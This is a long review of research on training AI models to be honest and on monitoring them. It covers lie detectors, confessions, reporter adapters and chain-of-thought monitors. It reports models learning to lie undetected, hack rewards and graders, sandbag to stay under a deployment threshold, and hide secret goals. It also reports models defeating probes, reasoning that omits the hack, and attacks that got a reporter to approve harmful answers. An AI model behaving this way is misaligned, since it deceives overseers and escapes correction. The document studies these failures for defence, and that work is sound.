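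Cundy and Gleave found that three factors decided whether their models became honest: the detector's accuracy, how much the model explored during training, and the penalty for drifting from an honest starting model. The table shows three of their models, each tested on the same 100 questions. The third column is calculated from the labelling formula, using 12% for detected lies.

| Algorithm | Catch rate | Labels favouring the lie | False answers after training |
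|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

For comparison, the original Llama model gave false answers about 22% of the time. Many of these came in conversations where, in the background facts, outsiders had forced the assistant to lie, or where the lie was harmless.

A high catch rate helps partly by leaving fewer undetected lies for the reward model to learn from. Among the 58,500 lies in the labelled data, a 95% detector misses about 2,900 and a 57% detector about 25,000. The researchers also trained a reward model directly on the three reward values to see what a more capable one would do. The assistant then needed a catch rate of about 75% to become honest, instead of 60%. This is worrying for more advanced systems, because their reward models will presumably learn more from fewer examples.

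That reward model recognised about 35% of undetected lies when the catch rate was 88%, and about 55% when it was 70%. Between the same two catch rates, the assistant's rate of false answers rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the difference in the reward model alone explains such a large increase. The feedback described above may explain the rest, since each undetected lie that training reinforces makes similar lies more common.

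A detector's accuracy also depends on how often it raises false alarms, since one that flagged every answer would catch every lie. In this experiment, truthful answers earned a reward of 1 whether or not the detector flagged them, so false alarms only took up the expert's time. The detector caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it flagged 1%. Catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. A developer trying to save on expert labour would be drawn towards the settings with fewer false alarms, which produced models that lied.

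Comparing GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the effect of exploration. DPO learns from the fixed pairs of answers and their labels, without using a reward model or generating any answers itself. Models trained with DPO gave false answers less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates, and the proportion rose gradually as the detector got worse. With GRPO, the proportion rose sharply to more than 85%.

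DPO models roughly reproduced the preferences in the labels, whereas GRPO could amplify or even reverse them. When 57% of lies were caught, 62% of the labels favoured the truthful answer, but GRPO still produced a model that almost always lied. During training, the model could try many answers to each question and find out which ones the reward model scored highest. DPO was safer in this respect, but algorithms that learn from a model's own answers, as GRPO does, generally give better results in other respects.

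The third factor, the drift penalty, is a standard part of reinforcement learning for language models. Developers usually include it to stop a model from producing strange text in pursuit of a high score. Training maximises

R − β × D

where R is the average reward and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of a reference model. The reference here was the Llama model after a round of training on the answers that the labels preferred, and it rarely lied. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

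In theory, the best response to this objective multiplies the odds of any answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward advantage over the alternative. An undetected lie has an advantage of 1 over the truth. If such lies make up 1% of the reference model's answers, a β of 0.1 lets them grow to over 99%, while a β of 0.5 holds them to 7%. If they start at 10%, the same β of 0.5 lets them reach 45%, so the penalty works less well when the reference model is less honest.

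The experiments broadly support this. With a catch rate of about 68%, around 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the rate of false answers fell towards zero as β increased. With a catch rate of about 91%, β mattered much less, probably because the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to favour them. β made no significant difference to DPO. Cundy and Gleave aren't sure that a strong drift penalty is practical for the most advanced models, since developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller values of β.

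### Larger models and unfamiliar lies

The original experiments used models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and showed no clear trend with size. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended them to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. A given β allows different amounts of drift in models of different sizes, so the researchers adjusted β during training to hold the drift constant.

With a catch rate of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The result for the largest model comes from a single run, but the trend at high catch rates holds without it. Larger models seem easier to keep honest by this method, but the largest still lied undetected in about one answer in seven, even with a detector far better than most developers could expect to have.

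The improvement came even though larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly at catch rates of 80% or less. The larger reference models lied less, which more than offset this. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two influences statistically and found that each separately predicted the final rate of undetected lies, and that in most sets of runs they mattered about equally. The analysis is correlational, but it supports the view that much of the final model's honesty comes from the starting model.

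The detector also has to suit the data. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared detectors set to catch 90% of lies. One trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of truthful answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other collections of true and false statements flagged 3.7% to 14% of truthful answers for Llama, and detectors trained on one of those collections flagged 43% to 67% for Qwen. A developer who sent every flagged answer to an expert would save little at those rates.

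The researchers also tried rejecting every flagged answer without consulting an expert. This worked about as well as the full method, even in a test where the detector flagged up to half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. The result is surprising, because this approach punishes a truthful answer whenever the detector raises a false alarm. It is encouraging for anyone who can't afford experts, but the researchers still advise keeping false alarms low.

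All these results depend on a narrow definition of lying. Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as deceptive only if the earlier conversation directly contradicted it. This makes the results easy to check, and their automated judge agreed with people on 91% of answers. But an answer can mislead without contradicting anything, and often a judge has no written record of the truth to consult. Hollinsworth and colleagues call the setting somewhat contrived, because a monitor that read the conversation could spot these lies more easily than a probe.

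A detector that works on one type of deception may work poorly on another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured detectors by the chance that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one. The best single probe raised this chance by 3.2 percentage points over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 10.8. The larger gain requires knowing in advance which type to look for. A developer's detector could therefore catch 95% of the lies in a training set but a much smaller share of the deception that matters.

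### Putting the probe in the reward

Cundy and Gleave kept the detector out of the reward itself. Two more recent experiments used a probe's score directly as a reward or penalty, and both improved the model's behaviour.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to correct or withdraw its own factual errors. Probes on a frozen copy of the original model supplied the main part of the reward, and a separate model with web search checked the results. Factual errors fell by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. The rest depended on using probes to flag likely errors for the model to fix. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe, and they acknowledge that more training could change that.

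Fel and colleagues gave a model number puzzles and a file of answers that it was told not to open. Ordinary reward training raised the rate at which it opened the file from about 15% of attempts to 100%. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly. They could count file openings without relying on the probe, so this was a real change in behaviour.

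In the version where the gradient passed through the probe into the model, as it did for the collaborating speech generator, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the other versions, it was between 87% and 90%. A new probe fitted to the trained model was at least 97% accurate in every version, so the information was still in the model. But a developer who kept using the original probe in the first version would have had little warning if the cheating had come back, which is one reason Cundy and Gleave recommend a held-out detector.

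## Can a model be trained to report its own faults?

Besides reading a model's activations with a probe, a developer can ask the model what it did, since the weights that produced a bad answer may hold information about what was wrong with it. But ordinary reward training does little to make the model's reply reliable.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on the same kind of arithmetic puzzle. The model had already learned to report its failures, but the reward depended only on solving the puzzle. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but reported between 26% and 90% of their failures. In the most extreme of eight further tests, the researchers resumed training ten times from the same half-trained model, changing only the random choices it made from then on. The resulting ten models reported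 between 11% and 88% of their failures.

Whether a model admitted a failure also depended on things that have little to do with honesty. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the answer was wrong didn't make them more consistent. A missing admission is therefore poor evidence that the model thought it had succeeded.

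### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness. This score never affects the answer's reward, so admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward the model got for it. The overseer can therefore cooperate with the model when grading the confession, even if it acts as an opponent when grading the answer.

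Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the incentive with a hard programming task. Suppose an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model learns to hack. It then has to write a confession, and the confession's judge can be fooled too. Let f be the chance that the judge accepts a false denial, h the chance that it accepts an honest admission, and A the reward the answer has already earned. If an accepted confession earns 1, the model's average reward is

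A + h for admitting the hack, and A + f for denying it

The model keeps its answer reward, A, whether it admits or denies the hack, so it gets more reward for honesty whenever honest admissions succeed more often (h) than false denials (f). If false denials succeed half the time, honest admissions need to succeed only slightly more often. If the model lost A by admitting the hack, the comparison would be between h and A + f. With A equal to 1, no judge could make the reward for honesty higher than the reward for lying.

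The argument holds even if the judge is often wrong, but not if the judge is easier to convince of innocence than of guilt. Barak and colleagues expect h to be high because an honest model can point to the line of code that cheats, leaving the judge only one claim to check. This is plausible for a hacked test but less so for a slanted summary, where the evidence of guilt may be no clearer than the evidence of innocence. A judge that accepted 80% of smooth denials and 70% of honest admissions would train the model to deny its faults.

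The model also has to detect that it did something wrong. Let p be its estimate of the chance that its answer broke a rule. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true admissions and true denials, 50% of false denials and 30% of false admissions. Admitting a fault then earns an average reward of 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), and denying one earns 0.5p + 0.9(1 − p). Admitting earns more only if p is above 60%, so a model that puts the chance of a mistake at 40% gets more reward on average by denying it. The space for doubts in the confession helps here, provided the judge rewards the model for using it.

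### What the training improved

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking and invented facts. The chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4% across all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. OpenAI reports that almost all the failures to confess came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

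In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter from a chef in sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, even labelling a twenty-word sentence "(12)". As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting answers with the wrong counts, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Its confessions were also highly accurate when it had followed the instructions, so it hadn't just learned to confess every time.

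The incentive argument predicts this improvement. But the researchers didn't repeat the training without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the reward caused.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but after bad behaviour it made the model more likely to name that behaviour as the reason it had missed a goal, and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test in which the model learns that a score above 50% will block its deployment. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues treat most of these as borderline cases, but the motive is the most important part of such a confession, because a developer who read only that some answers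 were wrong would probably suspect a lack of ability.

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic works on the same problem, questioned whether any of this showed greater honesty. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave but no clear reason to lie about it afterwards, and the model already confessed fairly well before it was trained to. Marks suggested that training had made the confessions more thorough rather than more honest.

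Barak and Wu agreed with much of this. They checked the untrained model's missed confessions and found no deliberate omissions, so there were none for training to remove. They replied that the model hadn't just learned what its training judge rewarded, because the tests used a different judge with different questions. Wu acknowledged that the training judge seemed to score longer confessions higher, that these might mention more faults just because they were longer, and that false confessions rose slightly on some tests. Barak and Wu also pointed to the weak-judge experiment as a case where the model had a natural reason to deceive. Marks doubted that confessions in that experiment would have become less honest even without the extra training.

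Marks's argument is stronger on the published evidence. More thorough confessions are still useful, but they don't show how a model that wanted to hide something would behave.

### Training models that lie

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a test suite of 32 dishonest models, described in *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of November 2025*. Training on honest self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings unlike the training data. In three of these settings, the researchers had first trained the model to lie about particular facts, and honesty training on unrelated matters made it lie less about them. This is good evidence that honesty can carry over to new settings, though nearly half of the responses were still dishonest.

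They also tried to create a separate honest channel, a marked block of text where training rewarded only the truth. They gave the block its own writing style, and in one version they trained the model to lie in ordinary replies to the same questions it had to answer truthfully inside the block. None of these versions beat general honesty training followed by a request to answer in the marked block. Confessions depend partly on the hope that a model will treat a protected channel differently, and these results don't clearly support that hope. Marks still expects the idea to work, since models often reveal plans in their chain of thought that they leave out of their answers.

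Fine-tuning a model to detect lies can add little. In research Anthropic published, fine-tuned lie detectors sometimes barely beat models that had only received instructions, and larger instructed models often beat the fine-tuned detectors.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found much stronger transfer from a simple exercise. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answers a factual question and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret goal and strict instructions to hide it. For example, while arranging a conference trip, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more.

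The trained model almost always admitted to having a hidden goal when Li and colleagues asked, and it made false admissions at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals detected with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal and scored 0. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its goal, depending on the task. It still pursued its hidden goals as successfully as before, so the method exposes bad behaviour but does not prevent it.

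The exercise works only if the model also learns to give the wrong answers. When Li and colleagues supplied the wrong answers and trained only the admissions, the model revealed no details of its goals on any task. The original GPT-4.1 already judged such answers correctly 99% of the time, so there was hardly any dishonesty to correct. Training it only to give wrong answers lowered that figure to 72%. The full exercise therefore seems to create some dishonesty and correct it at the same time, and the correction carries over.

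The admissions also had to match what the model believed. Li and colleagues used very difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the model to disown wrong answers it believed, but much of it returned when they trained the model to stand by those answers and reject the correct ones. The reports evidently have to be sincere for honesty to spread, but they don't have to be correct.

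Li and colleagues wrote both the secret goals and the orders to hide them into the model's instructions, so the model had to disobey in order to confess. In a separate test, the trained model followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this weaker obedience explains most of the result, but it could explain some of it. A goal that a model picked up in training might also be harder to draw out than one written in its prompt.

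Teaching a model to give wrong answers can also make it less accurate. A 2026 follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, used short factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally gets right. The model trained by the original method got 43% of them wrong. Li and colleagues had found no significant loss of accuracy on three difficult benchmarks, but the short questions are closer to the training data.

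The follow-up tried to avoid this damage by training GPT-4.1 on its own mistakes instead of foreign answers, meaning wrong answers it would never give. The resulting model had an error rate of 11%, compared with 48% for a matching model trained on foreign answers. But its honesty carried over much less when instructions told it to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. Under those instructions, the model trained on foreign answers confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, while the gap was 5 points for the model trained on its own mistakes. Perhaps a model can't learn sincerity by disowning answers it believes, but a small test found no difference between strongly and weakly held mistakes. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method is suitable only for auditing, not for a model that people will use.

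### A reporter in a removable adapter

One solution is to keep the reporter's training out of the model that people use. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) confine this training to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off. The main model answers with the adapter off. The software then switches the adapter on and adds a marker and an instruction to review the answer, and the model writes a critique ending in "pass" or "fail". Users never see the critique, and the software deletes it before the conversation continues.

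A reporter could do well in training by guessing what an outside reader would say, without using anything the main model knew. To make this harder, the researchers had Claude write two sets of instructions for each task, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. Claude saw the answers produced under both sets when it wrote the model critique, so it had evidence that someone reading only one answer would not have.

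The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its grader and to deny doing so. For example, it mentions countries' populations in brackets because it has learned that the grader rewards this. Half of the test responses contained such tricks.

| Reviewer | Tricks caught | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without an adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
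| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The trained model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| The same, adapter off while reading the response | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

Dietz and colleagues compare their 96% average with a baseline of nearly 0%, but the two figures use different measures. The baseline is the share of tricks caught. On the measure used for the 96%, a reviewer that never finds fault scores 50%, and an ordinary Llama model scores 72.2%. The tricks were also easier for outsiders to detect than the paper suggests, since ordinary Llama caught almost half of them with few false alarms.

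The improvement over ordinary Llama is still large, and some critiques described the invented biases in detail, including a fictional Oxford study that the model had learned about in training. The adapter must therefore have drawn on knowledge inside the model. Dietz estimates, in a research report also called *Split Personality Training*, that the adapter relies about equally on that knowledge and on clues in the text.

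The last row of the table doesn't quite fit this explanation. The reporter does better when the adapter is on while the model reads the response, even though the activations then differ slightly from those that produced the response. With the adapter off, they are exactly the same. The reporter may gain more from reading the response with its adapter on than it loses from the change in activations.

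As long as a developer doesn't use the adapter's verdicts to train the main model, the adapter can't affect the main model's answers, so the developer can make it as suspicious as they like. The reporter never approved a harmful answer in 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, but an automated attacker that targeted the reporter directly got it to approve one after about four attempts on average. Adding a sentence about such attacks to the reporter's instructions protected a Qwen model through 50 attempts but did not protect a Gemma model.

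### Rewarding an accurate self-grade

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that looks for faults in its own mathematical proofs while it can still repair them, whereas a confession comes after the answer is final. The developers first trained a verifier to grade proofs and used a second check, called meta-verification, to catch cases where the verifier reported faults that weren't there. They then trained the proof-writing model to produce good proofs and to assess them accurately.

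A simplified reward shows how this works. Let q be the verifier's grade for a proof and g the model's own grade, both between 0 and 1. If three quarters of the reward depends on the proof and one quarter on the self-grade, the reward is

0.75q + 0.25(1 − |g − q|)

A model that writes a worthless proof and grades it as perfect scores 0. If it grades the proof as worthless, it scores 0.25. If it finds the fault, repairs the proof and grades it correctly, it scores 1. Unlike a confession, the self-grade gives the model an incentive to fix its mistakes as well as report them.

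However, the reward measures agreement with the verifier. Suppose the verifier misses a gap and gives a worthless proof full marks. The model gets 1 for calling the proof perfect but only 0.75 for reporting the gap, so it learns to repeat the verifier's mistakes. *DeepSeekMath-V2* tries to reduce this risk by alternately improving the verifier and the proof writer, and by using more computation on proofs that are hard to grade.

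Verifiers still often fail to identify what is wrong with a proof. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested whether models could reject flawed proofs for the right reasons. The best model overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so for only 55.8% of flawed proofs. The open model gpt-oss-120b handled more than 95% of valid proofs correctly but only 32% of flawed ones. Counting only the verdict raised the average success rate on flawed proofs by 12.3 percentage points. A model's grade for its own work can also be right by luck, which is a good reason to check the faults it lists as well as the grade.

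### Faults the model doesn't know about

These methods can reveal only faults the model has some information about. Most of the missed confessions at OpenAI came from mistakes the model hadn't recognised. The adapter did well on most kinds of fault it hadn't been trained on, but very badly on invented statistics. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may produce a false figure without representing it as false, in which case there is no hidden knowledge to reveal. Barak and colleagues add that a confession's fixed format can leave out faults nobody thought to ask about.

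Models are also poor at predicting their own general tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine kinds of test, including tests for flattery, reward hacking and lying under pressure, then asked each model to predict its own behaviour. When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user objected, Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every academic subject in the test.

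The table shows how well different predictions matched a model's measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the test | 0.04 |
| The same, given its past results | 0.19 |
| The same, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
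| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to matter, so the models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general. A different model that read the same past results made better predictions than the model that had produced those results. The largest models were no better at this than the smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small advantage.

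The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the predictions partly described how it had behaved before the fine-tuning.

These results don't contradict the better results for confessions, because predicting behaviour across many situations is harder than reviewing one answer that is still in the conversation. But they do mean that a model's assurance that it would never cheat tells developers almost nothing about whether it would. When developers can't test a model directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend relying on the measured behaviour of a similar model, or asking what AI agents in general would do.

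## When should an overseer stay out of training?

Measuring a model's behaviour is more reliable than asking the model to predict it, but a measurement becomes less useful once training has rewarded the model for doing well on it. This is the main argument for using an observer, whose verdicts have no effect on training.

### Two ways to use the same test

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the argument with an imaginary developer who has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, one that pursues the goals its developers intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

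Suppose the developer trains 100 models, tests each one when it is finished and discards those that fail. Of the 10 aligned models, 9 pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass, so half of the 18 survivors are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) = (10/90) × (0.9/0.1) = 1

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance, so discarding the failures raises the aligned share from 10% to 50%.

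Now suppose the developer penalises models during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to defeat, so a tiny change to a misaligned model that fails would produce a misaligned model that passes. Training would then probably make that change, so nearly all 100 models would pass, but still only 10 would be aligned. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is MacDermott's best guess, since nobody can be sure which path training would take.

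MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. Bob puts the sentence on a poster first, so anyone who can't speak French looks up the translation before meeting him. A correct answer is much better evidence that someone speaks French when Alice asks than when Bob does.

Discarding models helps less when aligned ones are rare or the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several tests can make up for this, as long as their errors differ. In the original example, a second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%. If the same misaligned models passed both tests, the chance would stay at 50%.

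The calculation also assumes that each idea's chance of working is independent of the others. A commenter on the post objects that alignment might be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the most extreme version, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned, but that chance falls to 10% after one failure and about 1% after two, because each failure is evidence that alignment is hard. A developer who reports that a model passed should therefore also report how many earlier models failed.

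A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on a test can also raise the share of aligned models. If it raised the share from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, the developer would still do better than by discarding models that fail, since only 50% of those that pass are aligned. Discarding is also expensive, because only 18% of the models in MacDermott's example pass. The developer would need about 5.6 training runs on average, which would cost about $56 billion at the reply's illustrative price of $10 billion per run.

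Either method can turn out better. But a developer who trains on the test can't use it to tell whether the share of aligned models rose to 60% or stayed at 10%, because nearly every model passes in both cases. To find out, the developer needs a different test that was kept out of training.

### The dispute over reasoning and internals

The overseers most worth keeping out of a language model's training are those that read the model's chain of thought or activations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

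In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on how it reached that output or on what their analysis tools show. A model trained against those tools, he argues, learns to defeat them, and the developer can no longer find out what went wrong. He was responding to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025), which found that training against a chain-of-thought monitor can teach a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

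The rule is hard to follow strictly, as Mowshowitz admits. If developers repair a training task whenever the monitor catches a model cheating, the exploits that remain are the ones the monitor misses. MacDermott's developer also creates some selection pressure toward models that fool the test by keeping only those that pass. This pressure is much weaker than that of a training penalty, which can adjust the weights at every step, because each finished model yields only one pass or fail. It would grow if the developer used the results to choose what to try next.

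Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the blanket ban. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he points out that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Some goals may be easier to specify through internals, such as ensuring that a model doesn't behave well only because someone is watching.

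Nanda thinks the risk depends on the technique, and that passing the gradient through a probe is riskier than using the probe's score as a reward. Retraining the probe every 100 steps could be worse than leaving it frozen, because the model might end up with internals that no probe can read. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one. Nanda presents these as intuitions that need testing, but the number-puzzle experiment by Fel and colleagues supports the last one, since new probes worked well on the finished models.

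An intervention can also work even if it's possible to defeat. If a model can do well honestly, a probe only has to be harder to defeat than the honest solution is to learn. This may explain why a probe penalty worked for the puzzles, which the model could solve honestly, while weak lie detectors failed in an experiment where the model always got more reward for an undetected lie than for the truth.

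In a comment on Nanda's post, Bronson Schoen replied that having a detector held out of training matters most. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the internals. If a developer trains on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have learned to disguise its internals, and the developer has nothing left to check. Schoen also fears that companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes this kind of concealment, which would wrongly put the burden of proof on the technique's critics.

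Nanda answered that a model's internals provide many different signals, so if training breaks a simple linear probe, a more complex probe or a probe for another concept might still work. Nanda also doubts that current tools are good enough to justify keeping them out of training, and doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

Nanda and Schoen disagree less than it seems, because a developer could train on one detector and hold out another. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends dividing a varied set of detectors between training and evaluation. Whether this works depends on how much the detectors' mistakes overlap. Suppose MacDermott's developer has two tests and trains on the first until every model passes it. If the second test is unaffected, 50% of the models left after discarding those that fail it are still aligned. If models that learn to fool the first test also fool the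 second, the aligned share stays at 10%.

A detector can therefore be more or less held out, which may be why the speech detectors that Juvela and Wang held out did so badly. A developer could measure the overlap between detectors in advance by planting a fault in a copy of the model, training the copy against one detector, and checking whether the others still find the fault.

*Should you train against the monitor?* argues that the choice depends on where a developer's safety comes from. The monitor should stay out of training if safety comes mostly from catching bad behaviour, but there is less to lose by training against it if safety comes mostly from the model being aligned. The post gives a 35% chance that a developer with only one model to deploy should train against the monitor, and calls this "not a robust opinion at all". Basing the choice on the source of safety is sensible, but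 a developer needs a reliable check to know that a model is aligned.

Developers can also break the rule by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded chains of thought while training some of its models. It concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

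### How to score a chain of thought

Keeping a monitor out of training protects its independence, but the monitor also needs something informative to read. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, score a model's reasoning with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of good cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and leaves 90% of good ones unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and flipping a coin scores 0.25.

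The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a low score can mean that the model's reasoning is uninformative or that the monitor is weak. Researchers therefore often repeat the test with a second monitor.

### Cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether reasoning stays informative when no overseer grades it. They took three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and trained two versions of each on three tasks. One version earned its reward for doing what the prompt asked. The other had a faulty reward that favoured something else:

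| Task in the prompt | What the faulty reward favoured |
|---|---|
| Write an answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the one by Gemini over the one by Claude |
| Write a program that passes every test | Passing at least one test and failing at least one |

Both versions saw the same prompts, and both rewards depended only on the final output. The models with the faulty reward learned to hack it in 87% of their answers on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the task and the chain of thought and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal. It flagged only 18% of the hacks.

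The models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words after reasoning about how to stay within the limit. When scoring responses, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written each one. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

These models may not have been trying to hide anything. Training rewarded them for their outputs but not for explaining why they produced them, so their reasoning kept following the prompt while their outputs followed the reward. Removing the word limit from the prompt, so that it no longer conflicted with the reward, didn't solve the problem either. Average scores fell slightly, although one model became easier to monitor because it listed the many topics it planned to cover.

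The reasoning could still influence the output without mentioning the goal. When Yan and Hewitt gave an untrained model the reasoning from the word-limit task, it produced overlong answers about as often as when they gave it reasoning that openly stated the faulty goal. A long list of topics leads to a long answer, but a monitor may not identify the list as a plan to break the limit.

A more capable monitor helped only a little. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.6 Luna raised average scores by 0.09 and 0.12 on two versions of g-mean², but made no difference on the response-scoring task.

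The monitor didn't see the final output, so the 18% measures only what could be detected from the reasoning. An overseer who saw the answer could count its words, but a preference for Gemini would be harder to find because it appears only across many answers. Despite the word "degrades" in the paper's title, monitorability stayed low as the hacking spread, rather than falling from a high level.

### Teaching a model to state what its reward favours

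Yan and Hewitt propose a two-stage remedy called reward description training. It relies on the fact that a developer can see which outputs earned high rewards, even without knowing what is wrong with the reward.

In the first, the developer trains a model as usual and saves its answers to 50 questions every ten steps, along with their rewards. Another language model studies the answers to the five questions whose rewards varied most and writes eight possible descriptions of what earns a high reward. The developer adds each description to the prompt of an untrained model and keeps the one that raises that model's reward the most. For the word-limit task, one description correctly identified responses over the limit as the ones rewarded.

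The second stage starts again from the untrained model. Half of the attempts at each question include the description in the prompt, which leads the model to mention the goal in its reasoning. The software then updates the model as though the description hadn't been there, so the model learns to state the goal unprompted. The other half omit the description because the reward can favour mentioning the goal only if some attempts don't mention it.

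The monitor then flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%. The size of the overall improvement depends on which version of g-mean² is used. The reward-intent score measures how well the monitor identifies which reward a model was trained on, so flagging any output from a model trained on the faulty reward counts as correct. The intervention score measures how well the monitor identifies the hacks themselves. It also allows for hacks that would have happened anyway, such as an honest program with a bug that fails one test. For example, gpt-oss-20b produced programs counted as hacks 67% of the time with the faulty reward and 15% with the correct one, so the faulty reward accounts for (0.67 − 0.15) / 0.67, or 78%, of its hacks. A monitor that flags 78% of them gets full credit for that part of the score.

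The table shows averages for the three models, before and after reward description training.

| Task | Answers that were hacks | Intervention score | Reward-intent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% → 78% | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
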